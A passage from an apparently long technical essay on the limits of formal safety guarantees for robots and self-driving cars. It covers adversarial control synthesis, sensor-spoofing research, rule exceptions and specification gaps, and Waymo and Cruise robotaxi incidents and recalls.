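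The limits placed on the opponent are also assumptions. The drone's policy is the best response to interference of up to 0.2. An opponent who could push with 0.3 could cancel any command they predicted, and the calculated probabilities would no longer apply. The probabilities also don't cover an attacker who moves an obstacle instead of interfering with the commands, unless the designer has included that move in the game.

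Like GR(1) synthesis, the method becomes slow for larger systems. *Linear Temporal Logic Satisfaction in Adversarial Environments Using Secure Control Barrier Certificates* uses a function related to the control barrier function to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the robot succeeds at a task of limited length. That is enough for a designer who needs to know that the robot will succeed at least, say, 80% of the time under attack. When no policy can satisfy the whole specification, Niu and Clark instead minimise how often the robot breaks a safety rule, which requires deciding which rules it may break.

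### Tampering with commands and clocks

When a task has a deadline, an opponent can also attack the robot's clock. A robot that must arrive within five minutes may carry out a correct plan too late if its clock is wrong. LTL can specify the order of steps but not how much time they may take. *Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses a timed extension of LTL and considers an opponent who can both interfere with commands and falsify the times attached to measurements.

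The controller keeps a small memory of how far the reported time differs from its own estimate, and chooses its actions at random with probabilities that depend on this difference. The test used simulated traffic lights at four intersections, where the opponent could turn green lights red. The task was to reduce the number of vehicles on each of three roads to ten or fewer at the same moment, within five time units.

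Two fixed schedules, one with periodic green lights and one with permanent green lights on the main roads, succeeded 0% of the time because the opponent knew each schedule and cancelled every green light in it. The computed policy succeeded 33.3% of the time because the opponent could not always tell which light to attack. For one road alone, the policy succeeded 72.3% of the time. However, fixed schedules are a weak baseline, and a policy that adapts to traffic but ignores attackers would have been a more informative comparison.

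The controller raised an alarm only if its estimate and the reported time differed by more than two units, and two units is a large error when the deadline is five. An opponent who changed the time by less went undetected, even though hiding was not part of their objective.

Niu and colleagues point out that their setting differs from ordinary reactive synthesis, in which the players take turns and the controller has complete knowledge of its environment. An attack on the clock removes some of that knowledge, and an attack on the sensors removes much more.

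### False sensor data

A controller's guarantee is about the physical world, but the controller acts on what its sensors report. In the factory, somebody might move the obstacle into the Aisle while a falsified signal still shows it in the Walkway. The reported positions then satisfy the assumption at every step, so a monitor (a program that checks the assumption during operation) detects no violation if it reads the same signal. The robot drives into the obstacle, even though the recorded run satisfies both the assumption and the safety guarantee.

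Control barrier functions have the same weakness. Suppose the robot that must stop half a metre from a wall is one metre away, but false readings put the distance at 2.5 metres. The filter calculates correctly from those readings but allows four times the safe speed, and the robot reaches the half-metre limit in a quarter of a second.

Engineers usually guard against bad readings with an anomaly detector, which predicts each reading from a model of the motion and raises an alarm if the actual reading differs too much. Sensors are noisy even without an attack, so the detector must allow some difference, and an attacker can keep false readings within that limit. Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, showed that such an attack can make a safety filter overestimate how safe the system is. In their example, a pendulum balanced upright left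 its safe set, which the filter was supposed to prevent. Earlier attacks of this kind required detailed knowledge of the system, but they found that an attacker could learn enough by observing its signals.

Slow changes are the hardest to detect. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), detectors respond well to a sudden jump in a drone's readings, but don't raise an alarm during a gradual drift until the error is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its state. *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature* (2024) reports attacks that took drones well off course on straight and circular routes without triggering either of two detectors. When a drone was supposed to hover, the attack moved it almost 18 metres on average before becoming detectable. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation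 through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) describes a trade-off between how much damage an attack does and how easily it can be detected. A stricter detector therefore limits the damage but also raises more false alarms.

A monitor can also check for danger instead of evidence of an attack. The method in *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) checks whether any undetected attack could bring the system into an unsafe state within a set number of steps. It warns operators early if such an attack is possible, and otherwise they can carry on, even if an intruder is present.

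Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, trust no individual sensor. They assume only that an attacker has corrupted at most s of the robot's p sensor readings. For every combination of p − s readings, their program uses the robot's recent commands and a model of its motion to work out where the robot could be if those readings were correct. The filter then permits only commands that are safe for all of these positions. Their drone has two readings of each horizontal position and velocity. If the two position readings disagree about the distance to a fence, the filter chooses a command that is safe whichever reading is correct.

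In simulations and in flights with a real drone, this filter kept the drone safe during sensor attacks. The proof holds only if a suitable command exists at every moment, which Tan and colleagues say is difficult to check in general. When an attack left no command that was safe for every plausible position, the drone stopped in the air. That is reasonable for a hovering drone near a fence, but an aeroplane could not do it. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives conditions under which safety is possible against all sensor attacks, and these depend on the system's motion and the number of corrupted sensors. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies the same all-positions rule with less computation. None of these methods protects a robot against an attacker who corrupts more sensors than the designer allowed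 for.

### Other agents with their own goals

Most people near a robot are pursuing their own goals, rather than acting randomly or trying to make it fail. A controller that assumes the worst of them may refuse tasks it could easily complete. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis*, replace the opponent with a follower who has a task of their own. Both tasks are written in signal temporal logic, the logic with time limits used for the underwater vehicle's mission. The robot, as leader, announces its plan, and the follower responds with any plan that completes the follower's task. The robot's plan must succeed against every such response, but not against every physically possible action.

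The leader can solve this problem with a cooperative plan, which leaves the follower able to succeed, or an antagonistic plan, which makes the follower's task impossible. Once its task is impossible, the follower is assumed to stop interfering.

In the first simulation, a leader and a much weaker follower jointly steered one robot. Their tasks required it to visit different regions at different times. The antagonistic plan satisfied the leader's task with a margin of about 1.0 in the model's units of distance. The cooperative plan left a margin of about 0.36 and took eleven times as long to compute. Given these results, a leader concerned only with its own margin would choose to defeat the follower, so designers who want cooperation have to require it. The leader's choice is uncomfortably similar to that of the warehouse robot that parks in the lane and stops the cart.

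In a second simulation, two robots had to stay within one unit of a leader while doing their own tasks. The leader found a route that let all three succeed, but the detours left it with almost no margin for its own task.

The approach requires the leader to know the follower's task. Cui and colleagues also have both sides commit to a complete plan at the start and never adjust it, which they name as a limitation. The assumption that a thwarted follower gives up its task is even more doubtful, because a person whose way is blocked may push past the robot, and an opponent's only task is to thwart the robot.

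### Exploiting a vehicle that always yields

People who know a robot's rules can also exploit it without touching its commands or sensors. Suppose a self-driving car has a proven safety guarantee that it will stop for anyone on a crossing, and a liveness guarantee that it will reach its destination as long as the crossing keeps clearing. Pedestrians who know the car will stop have no reason to wait, and on a busy street they can keep the crossing from clearing. The assumption behind the liveness guarantee is then false, and the car can remain stopped indefinitely while still meeting its safety guarantee.

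Millard-Ball (2018) made this argument with game theory in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. A crossing resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both want to avoid a collision. A pedestrian can't be certain that a human driver is sober, attentive and willing to stop, but can be certain that a cautious autonomous car will stop. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to step out with impunity, which could slow the cars down in cities and discourage people from adopting them. The same change could also favour neighbourhoods designed for walking, which he saw as a benefit.

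The argument is strong because even a slight doubt that the car will stop can deter a careful pedestrian. Let w be the loss from waiting, L the loss from being hit and r the probability that the car will not stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if r · L < w. If waiting takes ten seconds and the pedestrian counts being hit as a loss of ten years, even a risk of one in 30 million makes waiting worthwhile. A proof that r is zero removes this deterrent.

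Real pedestrians do not calculate like this, and the evidence on whether they exploit a car's fixed rules is mixed. Rothenbücher and colleagues (2016), in *Ghost Driver*, hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and observed how people reacted to the apparently empty car. Most crossed much as they would in front of any car. But these were brief encounters with a novelty, and people need time to learn that a rule has no exceptions. In 2023, activists in San Francisco repeatedly immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They had learned a fixed response and used it to protest rather than to cross the road sooner.

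The remedy from the two-door example would have the car yield unpredictably. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox and colleagues, 2018) models a car and a pedestrian that signal their intentions only by their positions, and finds that the best policy for both includes a small probability of allowing a collision. Fox and colleagues took this as a reason to look for other signals and controls. No designer could put a policy that sometimes allows collisions in a safety specification. The robot at the two doors could act unpredictably without this problem because both of its options were safe.

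Cities can instead put up fences and signals or fine pedestrians who deliberately obstruct cars, and the cars' cameras could supply the evidence. These measures leave the safety guarantee intact, but they restrict pedestrians for the convenience of people in cars. A designer can also vary the car's speed and when it starts to brake, within the limits of the safety condition. This may make a hesitant pedestrian wait, but it will not deter one who knows that the car will always stop.

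## Why adding rules does not cover unfamiliar situations

A moved obstacle or a stronger current can make an environment assumption false. A robot can also cause harm while every assumption and guarantee holds, because the specification omits the hazard.

### Hazards without a proposition

Write L(w) for the sequence of sets of true atomic propositions that a run w produces. Because LTL uses nothing else, for any two runs w and w′ and any formula φ,

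if L(w) = L(w′), then w satisfies φ exactly when w′ does.

Suppose the factory robot crosses a dry Aisle on Monday, then on Tuesday crosses it through a patch of oil, past a warning sign. The specification has propositions for the positions of the robot and the obstacle, but none for the oil or the sign. If the robot gets across both times, the two runs produce the same sequence, so the oil does not affect whether the formula is satisfied, and a monitor that checks every assumption detects no violation. If the robot skids into the Walkway, the skid violates an assumption about move_1, but the monitor detects this too late to prevent it.

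A line of traffic cones is a harder case, because the robot detects every cone. Ravichandran and colleagues call such a line a contextual barrier: it closes off an area, although no single cone blocks the way. Suppose a warehouse robot is half a metre wide and its centre must stay 0.4 metres from every obstacle. With cᵢ for the position of cone i, the barrier function is

h(x) = (the smallest distance from x to any cᵢ) − 0.4

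If the cones stand 1.5 metres apart, the middle of a gap is 0.75 metres from the nearest cone. The value of h there is 0.35, so the filter lets the robot drive through into the closed area. A required distance of more than 0.75 metres would stop the robot from driving between the cones, but also from using any doorway narrower than 1.5 metres.

Circumstances at a particular place can also reverse a sensible rule. In their tests, Ravichandran and colleagues treat the grass beside a pavement as the wrong surface for a robot. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (2026) describes a walking robot with a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. The robot read a sign warning people off a gravel path because of road works, walked on the grass instead, and returned to the path at a second sign. Both judgements about grass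 are right, so a rule against walking on it needs an exception for road works.

### Exceptions to exceptions

A designer who learns about the cones can add a proposition, "the robot is between cones", and forbid it. The new rule stops the robot at the first site where two rows of cones mark a driving lane, so the designer adds an exception for lanes.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example of how such rules gain exceptions. A care robot should open the curtains when its user asks. If the user is undressed, it should keep them closed and explain why. If the user is also highly distressed, it should open them. Each new condition reverses the answer, and a fourth, such as a crowd outside the window, is easy to imagine.

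In *Circumscription*, McCarthy (1980) calls a related difficulty the qualification problem. Before people can use a rowboat to cross a river, its oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and compatible. A rule that listed all such conditions would be almost impossible to apply, and anybody could still think of another. McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a two-person boat. The solver proposes walking to a bridge, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. When McCarthy bans bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When shown the official solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

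McCarthy's remedy is to replace the list with one condition: the boat works unless something prevents it. For a robot that stacks blocks, the rule becomes

(nothing prevents moving x onto y) → (x is on y after the move)

The designer lists known obstructions, such as another block on top of y, as separate facts, and circumscription adds the conjecture that there are no others. A new fact can overturn the conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic an extra premise never invalidates a proof. The rule can now be short, but only because it assumes that nothing the designer left out will interfere. McCarthy considered circumscription a rule of inference in puzzles, where solvers agree that nothing unmentioned exists, but only a conjecture in real life.

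The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar conclusion about rules for people. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he attributes it to two limits on lawmakers. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet weighed quiet against children's pleasure in toy cars. For robots, the second limit is harder to overcome, because better sensors cannot determine what people want in cases where nobody has decided.

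Hart also wrote that complete rules would be possible in a world with a finite number of features, if lawmakers knew every way those features could combine. A synthesis algorithm works in such a world, because the only features are the designer's propositions. Open texture returns when perception software has to decide whether a toy car makes "vehicle" true. A designer can make the robot predictable by fixing the answer beforehand, but this settles the matter "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart put it.

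Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the plain cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's counterexample, in which patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban applied without knowing what it was for. The case against complete lists depends only on Hart's more modest claim. The council wants to keep out nearly every truck that drives into a park, so a detector that recognises trucks is useful even if it would misjudge the memorial.

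### A million combinations

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features of a place affect what a robot should do there, such as whether the floor is wet, a child is near or an alarm is sounding. These features allow 1,048,576 combinations. A designer who considered one combination a minute, day and night, would need about two years to consider them all.

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists things that engineers should consider when they validate a self-driving car, including funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, spilled cargo, low-flying aircraft and people who are exempt from the usual traffic rules. Koopman and Fratrik think that no such list is likely to be complete.

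The raw count exaggerates the difficulty, though, because one rule can cover many combinations. "Never touch a child" covers all 524,288 in which a child is near. Software testers don't need to check every combination either. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, one or two factors cause most software failures, and nearly all failures involve at most six. Testers can therefore check small combinations instead of complete ones. Eight well-chosen tests, for example, cover every combination of values for any two of 20 yes-or-no features. NIST reports that in several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught. But testers can combine only the factors they have named, so if a team has not thought of the cones, no number of these tests will reveal what they mean.

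Rules that are sound individually can also clash, as the herding robot's did. For *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024), Feng, Townsend and colleagues had ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others write 233 rules for nine systems, including care robots and a self-driving car. After the rule writers had reviewed their work by hand, a program found 20 situational conflicts in it, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) defines as possible situations that trigger a rule and eventually lead to a conflict. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions in the system's vocabulary. In one example, a care robot must keep a patient company after a fall, unless the patient can hear. Another rule forbids the robot to keep the patient company when it calls for support, so the two rules clash if a deaf patient falls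 just as the robot makes the call.

The program took less than a minute for each system and found conflicts that are hard to spot by eye. It also found gaps in all nine sets of rules, 38 in total, where a system could obey every rule and still do something its rule writers considered undesirable. The rule writers made most of their repairs by adding rules. For the self-driving car, which had to give way to emergency vehicles, they started with 19 rules and added 20. However, the program checks only for undesirable behaviour that somebody has described to it, so it too misses hazards that nobody has imagined.

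The process may also never reach a stable combination of rules and capabilities. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) treats this failure as a sign that no compliant machine is feasible for the job.

### Rules that a robot's sensors cannot apply

Designers sometimes know exactly which rule they want and still cannot state it in terms of anything the robot can sense. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, work out when this happens. They start from a complete trace, a record of everything in an endless run:

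ω = (x₁, u₁, y₁, x₂, u₂, y₂, …)

Here xᵢ is the robot's true state at step i, uᵢ is its action and yᵢ is the resulting sensor reading. A task T is the set of traces that count as success.

A condenser c is a function that keeps only part of the information in a trace. One condenser keeps the true states. Another keeps the actions and readings, which are all that most robots have. A third uses the actions and readings to compute, at each step, the set of states the robot could be in. A task is well-posed under c if

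c⁻¹(c(T)) = T

In words, no failed trace looks like a successful one once c has discarded the rest of the information.

The propositions in an LTL formula refer to one of these condensed records. The choice of record is the formula's grounding, which links its symbols to the world. Sakçak and colleagues prove that if a task is not well-posed under a condenser, no LTL formula with that grounding can specify it.

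One example is a corridor of ten cells. The robot may start in any cell, can move left or right, and has no sensors. Its task is to visit cell 1 at some point, which is written ◇x₁ when the propositions refer to true states. If the robot moves right at every step, it succeeds if it started in cell 1 but fails if it started in cell 2. Its actions are the same in both cases and it has no sensor readings, so the task cannot be expressed by a formula about actions and readings, or by one about the set of possible states.

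The main result compares the tasks that the three groundings can express. True states can express some tasks that actions and readings cannot, such as the one in the corridor. The reverse is also true for some tasks, such as obtaining a faulty reading from a noisy sensor. Actions and readings can express every task that possible states can, and possible states can express every task that both of the other groundings can.

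A robot that receives only distances may get the same readings from a line of cones as from a line of posts that it is free to drive between. No extra rule based on those readings can distinguish the two. The designer has to provide a better sensor or better perception software, or accept a stricter rule that treats both lines as closed. The corridor robot can follow a strict rule of moving left nine times, which brings it to cell 1 from any start. It can therefore carry out a task that nobody can specify in terms of its own records, but it wastes nine moves if it started in cell 1. A robot that cannot tell wet floors from dry ones would have to drive slowly on all of them.

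Sakçak and colleagues also warn that a formula with the proposition "the floor is wet" looks the same whether the proposition refers to the floor or to the robot's estimate of it. A reader can therefore mistake a proof about the estimate for one about the floor.

### What cautious general rules can cover

Even so, general rules may rarely fail. Hart thought that they work well in wide areas of life, where one feature matters so much that few circumstances change the verdict. His example is the rule against killing, which has few exceptions, such as self-defence, that are fairly simple to state. "Do not run into people" is a similar rule for robots, and it needs no list of costumes, postures or places. As a cautious default, a designer can also make the robot treat every unidentified object as an obstacle, which covers parcels, stray animals and much else that nobody listed.

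The default fails when the danger is not an object, as in the gaps between the cones. It is also impractical for robots that must touch unfamiliar things. In the 2026 tests with the walking robot, a control method that used only geometry failed to recognise a mannequin on the path as an obstacle, and the robot stepped on the mannequin's leg. A ban on stepping on anything unidentified would have prevented this, but a robot that walks over roots and rubble could then hardly move.

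Overly cautious rules can also stop a machine from doing its job. One set of rules that Feng and colleagues checked, for a system that monitors drivers' attention, was so restrictive that the system could not achieve two of its main purposes. A care robot strictly required to keep its distance from people could not help someone who had fallen.

### Fenced cells and open streets

Fencing off a factory cell gives engineers a practical way to make "nothing else is here" true, where McCarthy could only conjecture it. They can decide which parts and tools come in, and can fit the gate with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens it. In *Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots*, Flerlage, Wittkopp and colleagues (2026) describe robots on car assembly lines that rely on this closed-world assumption, with fixed rules and tasks specified entirely in advance, and consider such methods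 effective within their intended domains. Unexpected events, such as a dropped spanner, still happen, but they are few enough for engineers to add rules for them as they occur.

Companies can restrict self-driving cars on public roads to an operational design domain, which is the stated set of conditions the cars are designed for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. This avoids many difficulties, but the company does not control who else uses the street. Flerlage and colleagues give the example of a traffic officer who overrides the signals in a way that the car's training data did not include. This can happen on an approved street in fine weather, so the car can be inside its domain and still have no suitable response.

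### Where stopping is dangerous

Even if designers cannot list every situation, they can choose a default action for the ones they leave out. Many robots use a behaviour tree, a program that checks conditions in a set order and turns to a fallback when an action fails. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers must often write the responses to change into the tree beforehand. But the last branch can be a general instruction to stop when unsure.

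A rule to stop works very well for slow robots on flat ground. In the motion model of Ravichandran and colleagues, the robot stands still when the command is zero. The value of the barrier function then stays constant, so the left side of the barrier condition is zero. The right side, −α(h(x)), is never positive inside the safe set, so stopping there always satisfies the condition. In a warehouse, stopping usually delays the robot by a few minutes, until somebody comes to look.

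The robot first needs some sign that it should be unsure. At the cones, the collision filter computes a comfortable margin of 0.35 metres, so nothing triggers the stop. Ravichandran and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the robot identifies an unsafe area before entering it. A robot that recognised the cones only after passing them would stop inside the closed area.

A machine moving at speed v and braking at deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. A robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops within 25 centimetres. A car moving at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared travels 75 metres, and it still needs rules for what to do while it brakes. Ravichandran and colleagues leave high-speed driving to future work.

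Stopping is also dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing, a motorway lane or a corridor that people need to escape a fire. A care robot that freezes while lifting a patient may hurt the patient. Hart noted that drivers lose little by stopping to look and listen, unless their passenger is bleeding to death on the way to hospital. Robotaxis, too, have stopped in the wrong place. People who know that a robot stops by default can trigger this on purpose, as the activists in San Francisco did with their cones.

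Let p be the probability that a suspected hazard is real, H the harm from driving on into it, and S the harm from stopping on the spot. Stopping is the better choice when

S < p · H

In a warehouse aisle, S is so small that even a faint suspicion justifies a stop. On a level crossing, S may be as large as H, in which case no level of suspicion justifies stopping. The designer can write an exception that makes the vehicle clear the crossing first, and another for when the road ahead is blocked, but the list of exceptions grows in the same way as the rule about the curtains.

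A universal rule to stop when unsure still depends on an assumption about the environment, that stopping does little harm wherever the robot might become unsure. Engineers can check this assumption in a fenced cell or a quiet warehouse. On a public road, the robot may have to judge whether stopping is safe in a situation it has just failed to recognise.

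## Robotaxis in situations their designers did not cover

Robotaxis have to make such judgements on public roads every day, and US regulators publish much of what happens when the cars get them wrong. Most of the record concerns Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which carries passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees recalls of defective vehicles. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a new limit on where they may drive.

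These cases test how well engineers can design for situations they anticipate. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights, school buses, closed lanes and police officers, but its cars failed in versions of these situations that the plans did not fit. The failures do not refute any theorem, because Waymo's software is largely learned from data, the company does not publish its rules, and nobody has proved a guarantee for a whole robotaxi in city traffic.

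### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also ask a remote human agent to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

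Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Fortune described others that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

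Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Emergency workers moved two cars by hand. The total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, which Waymo did not count separately.

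The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule mostly worked. The waiting rule relied on an agent answering promptly, and that assumption failed because it is reasonable when one junction is dark but not when hundreds are dark at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Only another large outage will show whether this is enough, and the new method depends on staff marking the right region in time.

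Pulling out of traffic can be the wrong fallback too. On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over to reduce risk and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

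### Stopped school buses

When a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, drivers must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after stopping.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the cause. The software already had features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and moved off to clear the road.

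The conflict resembles the one between the herding robot's rules. A rough version in LTL, which is not Waymo's code, would be

□(bus_loading → stay)

□(in_the_way → ¬stay)

The August release changed when the software counted "in_the_way" as true but left both rules as they were. As a result, both conditions could hold at once, and the conflict appeared on the road. A conflict checker like the one Feng and colleagues used could have flagged the pair in advance, but an engineer comparing the rules before and after the update would have found no difference.

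In the incident that led to a federal investigation, NHTSA found that a Waymo car had stopped and then driven around the front of a school bus and along its left side, close to students getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. It filed the recall in December and reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

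Violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The August fault doesn't explain this violation, because the car had stopped correctly and moved only after the agent gave it a wrong answer.

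In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the update failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

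### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, as a collision filter would allow, and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

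Waymo attributes the May events to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Better recognition would not remove the second cause. If a lorry swerves, a closed lane may be the safest place to go when it is empty and the worst when workers are in it, so a fixed ranking of hazards would get one of these cases wrong.

A car can also recognise a hazard and still respond too weakly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an interim remedy that keeps cars away from faster roads when and where flooding is more likely.

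Because of the construction zones, Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled 3,871 cars. New software recognized the zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed cars that might be inside one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the company then recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

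On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective measures. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Waymo also withdrew from freeways in other states and recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy.

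### Police officers and emergency scenes

In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded that the companies find a solution (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). By the end of 2025, Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. The training is useful, but it shifts some of the work of adapting onto people who are already busy with an emergency.

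A second Waymo recall in November 2026 concerned hand signals at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

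Waymo has not published the exact mechanism, but it is easy to write a rule that fails in this way:

□(stop_signal → stay)

This rule requires the car to stay only while it detects the signal. If a van passes between the car and the officer, the car may go. The officer means something closer to

□(stop_signal → (stay W release))

Here W is a weak form of "until", so the car must stay until the officer releases it, or indefinitely if no release comes. To follow the better rule, the car must remember the order and reliably recognise a release. The rule also needs an exception for an officer who walks away without releasing the car.

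Waymo finished the hand-signal update on 6 November. On the same day, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol cars that were weaving across Interstate 280 in San Francisco to slow traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. An update about hand signals at intersections does not necessarily help a car interpret this other police method of controlling traffic. There is no public evidence yet on how well the update works at intersections.

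### Crash rates compared with human drivers

None of this shows that robotaxis crash more often than people do. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury, according to Potter. Such figures come from comparing two rates:

reduction = 1 − (robotaxi crashes per mile ÷ human crashes per mile)

The difficult part of comparing robotaxis with human drivers is estimating the human crash rate. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that rate from police crash records and mileage data for the same cities. They adjusted for unreported injuries and excluded freeway driving from the comparison.

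The company's role is one reason for caution. Another is the adjustment for unreported crashes, which raises the human rate and makes the robotaxis look better. But an 82% reduction puts the robotaxi rate at 18% of the human rate, so the human estimate would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the advantage. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims instead of police records and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. They still found a large reduction when they compared Waymo with recent human-driven models, so newer cars alone don't explain the result.

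There is less evidence about deaths. NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles as of July 2025. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a 30% chance of driving that far without a death.

Koopman, a critic of the industry's safety arguments, objects that a good average isn't enough. A fleet could have fewer crashes overall and still put more risk on a vulnerable group or break traffic laws that protect it. For example, Waymo reported no collisions from the August fault, so the school bus violations do not raise its crash rate, but a child crossing in front of a bus depends on every driver to stay stopped.

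Crashes also happen in familiar situations. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA is investigating and, citing Waymo, recorded minor injuries. A crash rate includes this event but omits the cars that drove through closed lanes without crashing, although those incidents may be a better warning of a future serious crash. I would not use either the crash rate or the record of closed-lane incidents as a substitute for the other.

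### Fixing one rule at a time

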